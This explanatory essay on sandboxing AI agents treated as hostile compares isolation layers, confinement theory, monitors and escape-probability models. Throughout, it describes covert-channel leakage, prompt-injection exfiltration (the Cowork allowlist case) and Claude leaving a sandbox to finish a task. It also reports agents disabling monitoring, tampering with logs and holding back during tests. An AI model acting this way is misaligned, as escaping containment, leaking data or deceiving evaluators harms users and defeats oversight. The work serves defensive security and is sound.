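# Best-effort containment and full guarantees in sandboxing AI agents that may turn hostile

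## What best-effort containment and full guarantees promise

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, changing files or opening network connections, and ordinary software carries them out. Operators usually run such agents inside a sandbox, an execution environment that limits the files, networks, credentials and devices a program can reach. Sandboxing is much older than AI agents. Maass and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, found an early use of the term in 1993 work on keeping a fault in one software module from affecting others. After reading ten years of conference papers, they defined a sandbox as an enclosure that imposes a security policy on the software inside it.

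A developer asks a coding agent on their laptop to fix a bug. The agent has to read the repository (the folder that holds the project's source code and its history), install a software package from a public registry, and send text to its model provider, the company whose servers run the language model. Without a sandbox, it does all this with the developer's permissions. If it were hostile, it could copy the keys to other servers, delete documents unrelated to the project, or plant code that colleagues will later run. The package contains strangers' code, which runs with the same permissions. The connection to the provider carries text off the laptop, and once encrypted, a copy of the developer's passwords looks much like a question about the bug sent to the same address.

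Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term "blast radius" in *How we contain Claude across products* for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Prasakis (2026), who presents *SideKernel*, a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, divides the damage by direction. A boundary between the sandbox and the host, the machine running it, protects the host's files and programs. A boundary between the sandbox and the network protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and outsiders from attack by the agent. Neither boundary is much use alone. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out the developer's keys, while an agent with unrestricted access to files could break out of the sandbox and gain network access anyway.

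### Assuming hostility without predicting its cause

Here, a hostile agent means one that the designer treats as an adversary with full power inside its sandbox. Prasakis states this assumption explicitly and says the reason for the hostility does not matter. An agent might follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection), or it might hallucinate something dangerous without any attacker involved. Anthropic's engineers divide the causes into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside, and add that a credential kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of these cases.

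The causes are hard to tell apart in practice, which is a good reason not to rely on the distinction. *Agentic AI Security*, a 2025 survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, lists badly worded requests and gradual drift over a long conversation among the things that can lead an agent to take harmful actions with no adversary present. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that looked routine, one of which was to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs, following the instructions of a user who meant no harm.

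An honest agent makes mistakes that have little to do with where the barriers are, and it mostly stops when a request is refused. A filter that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous commands therefore removes nearly all of the harm. Against a hostile agent, the same filter may give very little protection, because the agent can vary the command until one version passes. The risk then depends on whether a gap exists and how long it takes to find, rather than on how often an honest mistake would get through.

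Repeated attempts can make a prompt injection attack much more likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If the 100 attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), which is somewhat higher than the measured rate but of the same order. The attacker in that test is outside the model, but similar arithmetic applies to an agent that probes its own sandbox, and to an operator who runs a mostly reliable agent ten thousand times.

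Assuming that an agent is hostile sets the case in which the boundary must still hold, without predicting how any model will behave. A fair objection is that most runs of most agents are not hostile, and restrictions fit for an adversary burden all of them. Anthropic reports that its newer models do better on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But its engineers also report that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid, and that Claude has left a sandbox to finish a task it had been given. At the boundary, that agent's behavior looks the same as a malicious agent's.

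### The layers of isolation

Isolation methods vary in strength. For each, it helps to know what the agent still shares with the host and which hardware and software must work correctly for the separation to hold. Engineers call that hardware and software the trusted computing base. A small one has fewer places for a fatal flaw and is easier to inspect thoroughly.

The lightest form of containment is a set of operating-system rules that restrict a process. The agent's commands run on the host like any other program, and the host's kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and connections) blocks whatever the rules forbid. The agent shares the kernel and the file system with everything else on the machine, so the operator must trust the whole kernel and the rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that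 a sandbox is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

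A container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. It still shares the host's kernel, and the operator must trust that kernel and the software that sets up the container. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products and found that in the one built on ordinary containers, the kernel visible from inside was the host's own, with the same version string. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore affects the container too, unless the host has been patched against it. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, have a rival design to promote, but the architecture supports their claim that "containers are not a sandbox", since one flaw in the shared kernel can be enough for an escape.

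gVisor itself belongs to the next layer, the user-space kernel. It places a second kernel, an ordinary program called the Sentry, between the agent and the host. The agent's requests go to the Sentry, which carries them out with its own code and makes only a short, fixed set of requests to the host kernel. A slightly more trusted companion process deals with files. The host kernel is still shared underneath, but the agent cannot address it directly. The operator must trust the Sentry, its companion, and the part of the host kernel that they use. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the design also depends on the host for defence against hardware attacks and against programs that exhaust the machine's resources.

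A microVM gives the agent its own complete kernel and only a minimal set of virtual devices. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, separates the microVM from the host, but the agent and the host share the processor and physical memory. The operator must trust the processor, the hypervisor, and the program that imitates the devices. Prasakis observes that a hostile agent that takes over its own kernel must still escape the virtual machine monitor to reach the host.

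A full virtual machine (VM) provides the same separation but emulates a more complete computer, so the operator has to trust more device code. Because that code can be more complicated than a plain request to a kernel, gVisor's developers warn against treating virtualisation hardware alone as proof of security. The order of these layers therefore describes their architecture and is only a rough guide to their strength, since a badly built VM can be easier to escape than a well-built container.

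A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The VM still shares a physical machine with the host, which allocates its processor time and memory and can withhold them. Intel lists the trusted computing base of its version as the Intel platform, a security module, and the software inside the VM. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the technology as adding a misbehaving host to the list of attackers and shielding the guest from it. An operator who puts a hostile agent in a confidential VM therefore protects the agent from the host. The technology helps with containment when it protects whatever watches the agent. This is usually a supervisor, which is software that checks the agent's file, network and credential requests against a policy.

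With physical separation, the agent runs on its own machine and shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anything of value. The remaining routes out are the links between machines, such as a network cable, a storage device, or a person who reads the output and acts on it. The operator must trust those links and the equipment that filters them. One argument for physical separation is that any code on a machine, even if sandboxed or virtualised, may be able to exploit hardware side channels, which leak information through the processor's physical behaviour. gVisor's developers say it does not in general stop these. However, the coding agent would still need its package and its model provider, and if a cable connects it to them, the operator must again secure the network boundary.

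### Two standards and what they leave out

Most of the sandboxes that Maass and colleagues reviewed came with a claim either that they enclose a set of threats or that they make successful attacks harder to write. A full guarantee is much like the first claim, and best-effort containment is much like the second.

Best-effort containment is isolation that makes escape harder, slower or easier to notice, without claiming to make it impossible. A precise best-effort claim specifies the attacker's resources, a time or a probability. For example, it might state that an attacker of a given skill, with resources of at most c, has a probability no greater than p of escaping within time t. The time a hostile agent needs to get past a boundary is the delay, which defenders can use to notice and respond. Most best-effort claims don't include numbers, such as the heading "Limiting Exposure" that gVisor's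 developers give their statement of goals.

A full guarantee is a claim that, if a list of assumptions T is true, a property P holds for every behaviour open to an adversary A. It is "full" because it covers every such behaviour, however narrow P is. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), which describes a hardware prototype, makes a claim in this form. It states four guarantees and lists what they exclude, including denial of service and the misuse of services the agent is authorised to use.

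A best-effort boundary weakens as attackers improve, and the operator may have some warning. If one assumption behind a full guarantee is false, perhaps because the hypervisor has an undiscovered flaw, the operator can no longer rely on the guarantee, although the boundary may still hold. Even when all its assumptions are true, a guarantee can be too narrow to prevent the harm the operator had in mind.

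Suppose the coding agent's sandbox guarantees that no process inside it ever reads a file outside the project folder, and the guarantee holds. The agent can still delete the project, insert a flaw that the developer ships to customers, or send the entire source code to an address it is allowed to contact. Operators usually restrict where the agent can send data with an allowlist, which lists the destinations or services it may contact. The model provider has to be on that list, or the agent stops working.

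Something very close to this happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist correctly let the traffic through because it went to Anthropic's own address. The engineers said that the sandbox had worked perfectly and the data had left anyway. They had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and they now prefer to treat each entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that destination. They fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credential. A broader property, such as "nothing from this folder reaches anyone but the provider", would come closer to what users want, but it is hard to guarantee because of covert channels,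 which are ways to pass information through something not meant for communication, such as timing.

One could avoid all of this by giving the agent no files and no network. That guarantee is easy to state and not hard to keep, but the agent then can't fix the bug. Any comparison of the two standards therefore also has to consider usability, which has at least four parts: how many tasks the agent completes, how often it interrupts someone (with permission prompts, for example), how fast it works, and how much effort the sandbox takes to set up.

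Usability also affects security directly, because a sandbox gives no protection when people leave it switched off. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, and of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and he treats the result as an informal signal, which seems right. Sandboxing is difficult even for experts. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) describes a trial with seven developers experienced in seccomp, a Linux mechanism for restricting a program's requests to the kernel. Each developer took a different approach to sandboxing the same application.

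### What evidence can bear on each standard

A full guarantee covers every behaviour of the agent, so a single escape refutes it and no finite number of tests can establish it. Establishing it requires a proof and some reason to believe that the proof's assumptions hold on the machine in question. Maass and colleagues found few proofs in the literature they reviewed, which ends in 2014. Six papers proved that a mechanism correctly enforces one fixed policy, and nobody tried to prove that a mechanism enforces every policy its users might write. Many of the other papers argued, in effect, that the sandbox was secure because its design was secure.

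Tests are the right way to support a best-effort claim, provided that they record the attacker's skill, the time spent and what the defenders noticed. Incident reports and the history of flaws and repairs also help. All of this evidence describes past attackers, so a delay measured against one generation of models may not hold for the next. A lack of published vulnerabilities is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it may reflect a lack of testing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published vulnerabilities for libkrun, the software underneath one of their five products, but they also found no public programme of automated testing and no academic study of it. They left libkrun out of their ranking on that measure because they did not want to treat unmeasured software as safe.

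Claims that a sandbox is usable need separate evidence from people doing real work. Maass and colleagues found that all but four papers measured how much the sandbox slowed the software, but none focused on usability.

Real deployments mix these kinds of evidence because the boundary around an agent has many parts. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim should be treated as no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. In the coding agent's case, if a proof covers the hypervisor and a week of testing covers the program that filters network traffic, then the claim that source code cannot reach a stranger is only as strong as that week of testing. Anthropic's record fits this rule rather well. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but the allowlist proxy that its own engineers wrote failed.

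## What theory says can be guaranteed about a hostile program

Nobody can prove that a sandbox works without first stating what it should prevent. Computer scientists have tried to define this for untrusted programs since the early 1970s. Their results apply to AI agents with little change because the results don't depend on why a program misbehaves.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, which he called a service. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files. The service may still do the job badly, but the customer will have the wrong output as evidence. It may also leak the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that could confine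 any program, and he accepted that some programs would stop working as long as none could leak data.

His examples start with obvious leaks. A service with a memory could store the data and give it to its owner when the owner next calls it. It could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner's program a message. It could also encode data in its bill, since the owner gets a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but doesn't eliminate it. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the refusal conveys a bit of information. The service could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running there could detect the change in speed.

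Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an unconfined program can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information but can carry more. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, are not meant to carry information. The coding agent's repository is a storage channel, because a colleague or a later session will read it. The agent's requests to the model provider are a legitimate channel, and the timing of those requests is a covert one.

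To close these channels, Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. With that condition met, it is enough to bar the program from calling any other program, a rule of total isolation. He thought this rule "quite impractical" because a program depends on the supervisor (his term for the operating system) even for its share of processor time. His looser transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or it is also confined. The supervisor can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

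Masking requires that the caller, not the confined program, determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, Lampson compared this to a purchase order, in which the customer works out the price in advance from the vendor's published terms and the vendor can refuse the job. Enforcement requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses.

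A developer could mask some of a coding agent's channels this way by paying a flat fee and sending one request every ten seconds, whether or not the agent needs it. The text of the requests is harder to mask because the agent chooses which files and command outputs go into them, and a developer who specified all of that in advance would already have done much of the agent's work.

The rules also depend on someone having found every channel. Lampson doubted that this could be done rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as a sufficient list only to make a plausibility argument.

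### How much a slow channel can carry

Enforcement may require too many resources. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the covert channels' capacity, which is the highest rate at which they can carry information reliably. Noise reduces capacity, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will still get a message through if the program has any effect on the system, however small.

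A secret of n bits takes n/C seconds to leak through a channel that carries C bits per second. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 4 minutes and 16 seconds. In a day, the channel can carry 86,400 bits, enough for 337 such keys. A one-gigabyte repository, which is 8 billion bits, would take about 250 years.

If the operator makes the channel a thousand times slower, leaking the repository would take 250,000 years, but leaking the key would still take only three days. To hold back one key for a year, the operator would have to keep the channel below one bit every 34 hours. Limiting bandwidth therefore protects large files much better than short secrets, and it protects a large file only as a whole. A hostile agent can leak just the valuable paragraph, or the single bit that answers "will they accept our offer?" An attacker also doesn't need the entire key. After 200 of its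 256 bits have leaked, 2⁵⁶ candidates remain, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all.

It helps to replace keys often. If a key expires after an hour, a channel slower than about 0.07 bits per second cannot leak all of it in time. This does not protect medical records or trade secrets, which do not expire. For credentials, it is safer to keep them out of the sandbox altogether, as Anthropic's engineers advise. An agent can use several channels at once, so an operator who relies on a bandwidth limit must add up the capacities of all of them, and no limit applies to a channel that nobody has listed.

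### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security that does not treat each channel separately. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on their paper, explains that a policy defines the security requirements and a separate model describes the system, so verification means showing that the system satisfies the policy. Their policies state which domains (users, or groups of users or programs with the same rights) may affect which others. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) says that one domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

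Rushby's formal version describes a machine that starts in a state s₀. Here run(s₀, α) is the state it reaches after a sequence of actions α, output(s, a) is the result that action a returns in state s, and dom(a) is the domain that performs a. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a:

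output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

In other words, whoever performs a must get the same answer as if the forbidden domains had done nothing.

Suppose an agent and an outsider share a computer with a 100-gigabyte disk, and the policy forbids the agent to interfere with the outsider. The agent writes a 10-gigabyte file. If the outsider then lists their own files, they get the same list whether or not the agent's action is part of the history, so the equation holds. If they ask how much disk space is free, the answer is 90 gigabytes with the agent's action and 100 without it. The machine therefore fails the test, even though the outsider never read the agent's file. The agent could send the outsider one bit per query by choosing whether to write such a file beforehand. Giving each a fixed half of the disk would close this channel.

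Checking every possible sequence of actions would never end. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which Rushby restates, replaces that check with three conditions on single steps. First, if two states look alike to a domain, that domain must get the same output from the same action in either state. Second, the two states must still look alike to it after any single action is applied to both. Third, an action by a domain that is not allowed to interfere with it must leave its view unchanged. If all three hold for every step, induction on the length of the sequence proves the equation for all sequences, which makes machine-checked proofs about real systems conceivable.

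The equation compares only the outputs that the model includes. If the model has no clock, a machine can satisfy the equation and still leak information through timing. This is one reason to read a guarantee's exclusions closely, such as Airlock's exclusion of some covert channels.

Strict noninterference is also too strong for a useful agent. If the agent may not interfere with the developer, the purge deletes everything the agent did, and the developer must see exactly what they would have seen had it never run, which rules out even a bug fix. The developer could apply the rule only to outsiders, but a coding agent affects them too, because its requests reach the package registry and the model provider, and the finished program reaches customers.

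Rushby's report deals with policies that allow information to flow only through chosen intermediaries. One example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass that leaves it readable so the network can deliver the message. The policy permits no other route. Formally, an action on the private side may affect the network only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between.

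For an AI agent, the intermediary might be a filter or a human reviewer, and a proof could show that everything the agent sends passes through it. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem, and for agents it is most of the problem. In the Claude Cowork case, all the traffic went through the allowlist and was still allowed out.

Even the definitions have been hard to get right. Rushby wrote that Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect. He argued that a theorem in Haigh and Young's later treatment was also wrong, and he used a computer to check the proof of his replacement theorem.

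### Can anyone decide in advance whether a program is harmful?

Instead of restricting a program, one could inspect it first and run it only if it will do no harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no procedure can correctly judge whether a program is harmless for every program. Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

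No algorithm can always decide correctly whether a program harms people. If one could, it would also solve a problem that is known to be unsolvable. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. T by itself hurts nobody, so the new program does harm if and only if T stops. An algorithm that detected the harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, which no algorithm can do for every T and I. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

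What can be guaranteed depends largely on the definition of containment, which here requires a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A sealed room with no door would fail this definition, because it also stops harmless programs. Operators can tolerate false alarms, but they lose the work of the harmless programs that are stopped.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint with the same proof, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they call "total containment" impossible and add that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. They also explain that undecidability means no single method covers every case, though individual cases may still be solvable. Even small programs can be difficult, and they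 cite one with only five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

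That last suggestion does not help the coding agent's developer much, since the agent's job is to write and run new programs. On this point Alfonseca and colleagues have the stronger argument. But the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs applies well to the sandbox. A hypervisor or supervisor is a particular program, and its designers can keep it small and write it so that others can check it.

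The impossibility proof also suggests a way to proceed. In the proof, T is harmless because an abstract computing machine has no contact with the outside world, so all the harm comes from one explicit step at the end. A sandbox that blocks that step contains the program, even if nobody knows whether T would ever stop.

### Stopping a forbidden step

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can achieve by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls, most operating-system access controls and the supervisor around an agent are all monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done with different data.

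Schneider proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, which is a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. If Γ is the set of acceptable executions, σ any execution and σ[..i] its first i steps, then Γ is a safety property when:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point and cannot be undone afterwards. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. After that, it terminates the program at any attempt to send. It doesn't need any information about the program's purpose. The coding agent would break this policy as soon as it read a source file and then contacted its provider, but "connect only to these addresses" is also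 a safety property.

A monitor cannot exactly enforce a policy against information flow. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the program would have sent a different message had the secret been different, and the monitor cannot observe that other execution. It can only enforce a stricter policy that blocks some innocent behaviour along with the leak or, in the extreme case, forbids every execution.

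A monitor also cannot guarantee that the agent will eventually fix the bug, because any unfinished run might still succeed. It cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a shared resource, because time keeps passing even if it stops the program.

The theorem holds only if the monitor observes every relevant step, the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and the monitor can stop the program. In the file example, "send" has to include every way of sending a message, some of which may be, in Schneider's words, "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Lampson had the same difficulty with his list of channels, and a hostile agent would concentrate on exploiting it. Several monitors together do enforce all of their policies at once, however, so operators don't have to build a single monitor for everything.

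### What the 2017 guidelines asked for

Schneider's conditions are hard to meet with flawed software. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public vulnerability database for common sandboxing and virtualisation products and found that every major one they checked had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. They were planning for AI with human-level abilities or better, and saw containment as a way to test such systems safely while researchers worked on more lasting solutions.

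Since any component might fail, they asked for several dissimilar layers, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container. They also asked for tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. The shutdown penalizes a failed escape attempt and keeps the AI from building on its progress. The tripwires they thought feasible at the time detect technical signs, such as code running where it should not. Detecting a plan to deceive the developers would have required knowledge of the AI's internal workings that nobody yet had. They warned that developers might switch off a tripwire after too many false alarms.

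Besides software measures, the guidelines call for training staff to resist manipulation and letting the AI learn as little as possible about its container. Babcock and colleagues thought such secrecy practical because researchers control everything a contained AI learns. That assumption fits a coding agent badly, since its model has probably read the public documentation of the sandbox it runs in. They also considered physical disconnection insufficient, because it does not protect the monitoring systems, the hardware or the integrity of the tests.

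Babcock and colleagues graded containment by strength and cost. Heavy containment needs strong theoretical reasons to believe that no AI could get around it. One example is limiting the output to a few yes-or-no answers, since ten such answers carry at most ten bits. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware or constant outside supervision, keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Light containment includes hardware virtualisation, firewalls and software sandboxes. By that classification, most of the isolation around coding agents today is light, which they thought unlikely to hold a superintelligent AI. They tested none of this, and their guidelines are best read as a specification for a container that someone else would have to build.

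### Guarantees for the coding agent

If Schneider's conditions hold, the developer can guarantee that the agent never opens a file outside the project folder, never connects to an unlisted address and never publishes code without approval, because the supervisor can recognise and refuse each of these steps. The developer can also guarantee a numerical limit on leakage through a known channel. For example, if the agent may send only one message of exactly 1,000 bytes each hour, on a fixed schedule, the contents of those messages can leak at most 8,000 bits an hour.

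No monitor can guarantee that nothing leaks while the agent composes messages from confidential files, or that the agent will finish the job. A hidden flaw in the code the agent writes is a different problem, because it does its damage later, on a customer's computer. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result and shows that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The developer therefore can't have a tool that accepts every safe program and rejects all others.

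Proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, offers a way around this for individual programs. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys a given policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking is mechanical and requires no trust in whoever wrote the proof, so the developer could demand one even from a hostile agent. However, the checker would reject harmless programs that come without a proof, and someone must first write the policy formally, which is manageable for "never reads outside this folder" but much harder for "contains nothing an attacker could use".

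## When delaying an attack is enough

A boundary that would take a hostile agent a month to break may be good enough for a one-hour session. The operator needs an estimate of how long escape would take and an alarm that goes off sooner than that, but doesn't have to prove that escape is impossible.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems, and two more from physical security that it describes as applying to computers "only imperfectly". One of these two is the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. For example, a person who types a guess every five seconds needs 26 days to try all 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords, while a computer that makes a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. But this calculation only works for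 attacks that try every possibility. Many mechanisms can't be beaten that way, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long that takes. An AI agent trying to escape from a sandbox usually has to search for such an error.

Their other borrowed principle was to record a compromise reliably instead of preventing it. They pictured an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the next user will know. If the papers contain a tactical plan, its owners can make a new one, and the stolen copy becomes worthless. However, breaking into a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase the records.

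Both principles suit AI agents better. An operator can run the same model in copies of the same sandbox thousands of times and count the escapes, which is impossible with a human burglar. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes such a test, which puts one sandbox inside another to protect the machines outside. Records are still vulnerable. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. They propose anchoring the log in an outside ledger that only accepts additions. This makes later changes detectable, but the operator has to trust the ledger.

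### The time-based rule

Winn Schwartau, a security author, combined delay and detection in a single rule. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners and vendors, and two years later he explained the main one in Times Higher Education. A network is secure if its protection lasts longer than the defenders take to detect an attack and react to it:

P > D + R

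Here P is the protection time (the delay), D the detection time and R the reaction time. Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop. If the window offers no protection, the robbers have D + R = 121 seconds, nearly all of it police response time, so glass that holds for longer would defeat them. But he also allows 40 seconds to handle the call and one to four minutes for the drive, so the robbers could have 280 seconds. The rule therefore has to hold for the slowest likely response.

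*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a case in which only the reaction failed. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight and reported the hijacking to ground control himself. The Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02. A hostile agent could wait to attack until nobody is on call.

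Schwartau called protection "unmeasurable" and advised defenders to speed up detection and reaction instead. The advice is sensible, but it leaves one side of the rule unknown. Farhang and Grossklags looked for real values in a public database of 5,856 security incidents up to 2016. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malware, 150 had an exact discovery time, averaging 198 days. Only five had an exact time for the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. In the four of these that also had a numerical discovery time, the thief had finished before the victim noticed. These are all publicly disclosed breaches, so they can't show how often the rule succeeds, and Farhang and Grossklags thought there was too little timing data for robust conclusions.

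The rule also depends on when the defenders' clock starts. P > D + R is useful if they can notice an attack while it is still in progress. Farhang and Grossklags make the pessimistic assumption that they can't, and that they discover a break-in only through a periodic check after it has succeeded. When checks are frequent enough, the attacker then controls the system for this fraction of the time:

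(t_D/2 + d + r) / t_A

The defender checks every t_D hours, the attacker strikes every t_A hours, and d and r are the detection and reaction times. The formula does not include protection time, which is how long the boundary takes to break. Suppose attacks come every 100 hours, checks come every 20, and detection and reaction together take 10. The attacker then controls the system 20% of the time, whether the boundary takes two or eight hours to break. Halving the combined detection and reaction time reduces this to 15%. A stronger sandbox gives defenders time to respond only if they can see attempts to break it.

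### The chance of at least one escape

A fixed protection time is too simple for an agent that searches for flaws, since it may get lucky in the first minute. A better model gives the agent an escape rate λ, the chance of escape per hour over a very short interval. If we divide T hours into n short intervals, the agent fails to escape in all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as n grows. For N independent agents we multiply these probabilities together, so the chance of at least one escape is:

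1 − exp(−λNT)

At an illustrative rate of λ = 0.001 per hour for each agent, or one escape per thousand agent-hours on average, one agent running for 8 hours escapes with probability 0.8%. With 1,000 agents running for 24 hours, λNT is 24, so at least one escape is almost certain, and the first comes after an hour on average. The sandbox is identical in both cases, so nobody can say how secure it is without knowing how many agents will use it and for how long.

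Some evidence supports a constant rate. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers have little success while they are learning, much more while they use standard attacks, and little again once they have to invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as they would be with a constant λ. An AI agent may skip much of the learning phase if its training covered the standard attacks.

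An operator can also use the formula to work out how much testing is needed. If no agent escapes during H hours of tests, the operator can be 95% confident that λ is below about 3/H. Showing that λ is below 0.001 therefore takes 3,000 hours without an escape, which is practical. To keep the chance of any escape among 1,000 agents to 1% a day, λ must be below about 0.0000004. Showing that takes about seven million hours without an escape, or ten months of running all 1,000 agents continuously. The result only holds if the agents tried as hard to escape in the tests as they would in real use, and a hostile agent could hold back during tests.

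### When fresh environments help

Many operators destroy the sandbox after each session and start the next one in a clean copy. Open Security Architecture's *SI-14 Non-persistence* assumes that some attacks will succeed over a long period, so this control aims to give adversaries too little time to exploit vulnerabilities. Whether resetting the sandbox works depends on how many steps an escape takes.

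Suppose an escape takes three successive steps, such as taking over a process, then the kernel, then the hypervisor, and the agent completes each at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The total time follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution, which *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) also uses for a chain of exploits. If μ is the rate for each step, the chance of finishing all three within t hours is:

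1 − exp(−μt) × (1 + μt + (μt)²/2)

The chance of escape is about 99% in one 80-hour run (μt = 8) and 4.7% in one 8-hour run. Over ten separate 8-hour runs, it is 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, rather than 99%, because the agent loses its progress at every reset. The table compares this with a single-step escape at an illustrative rate of 0.01 per hour.

| 80 hours of work, divided into | Three steps, each at 0.1 per hour | One step at 0.01 per hour |
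|---|---|---|
| One 80-hour run | 99% | 55% |
| Ten 8-hour runs | 38% | 55% |
| Eighty 1-hour runs | 1.2% | 55% |

Resetting does not reduce the risk of an escape that depends on a single memoryless event. An agent that has searched for seven hours without success is no closer to escape than one that has just started, so it has no progress to lose. But when an escape takes three steps, halving an already short session cuts the total risk to about a quarter.

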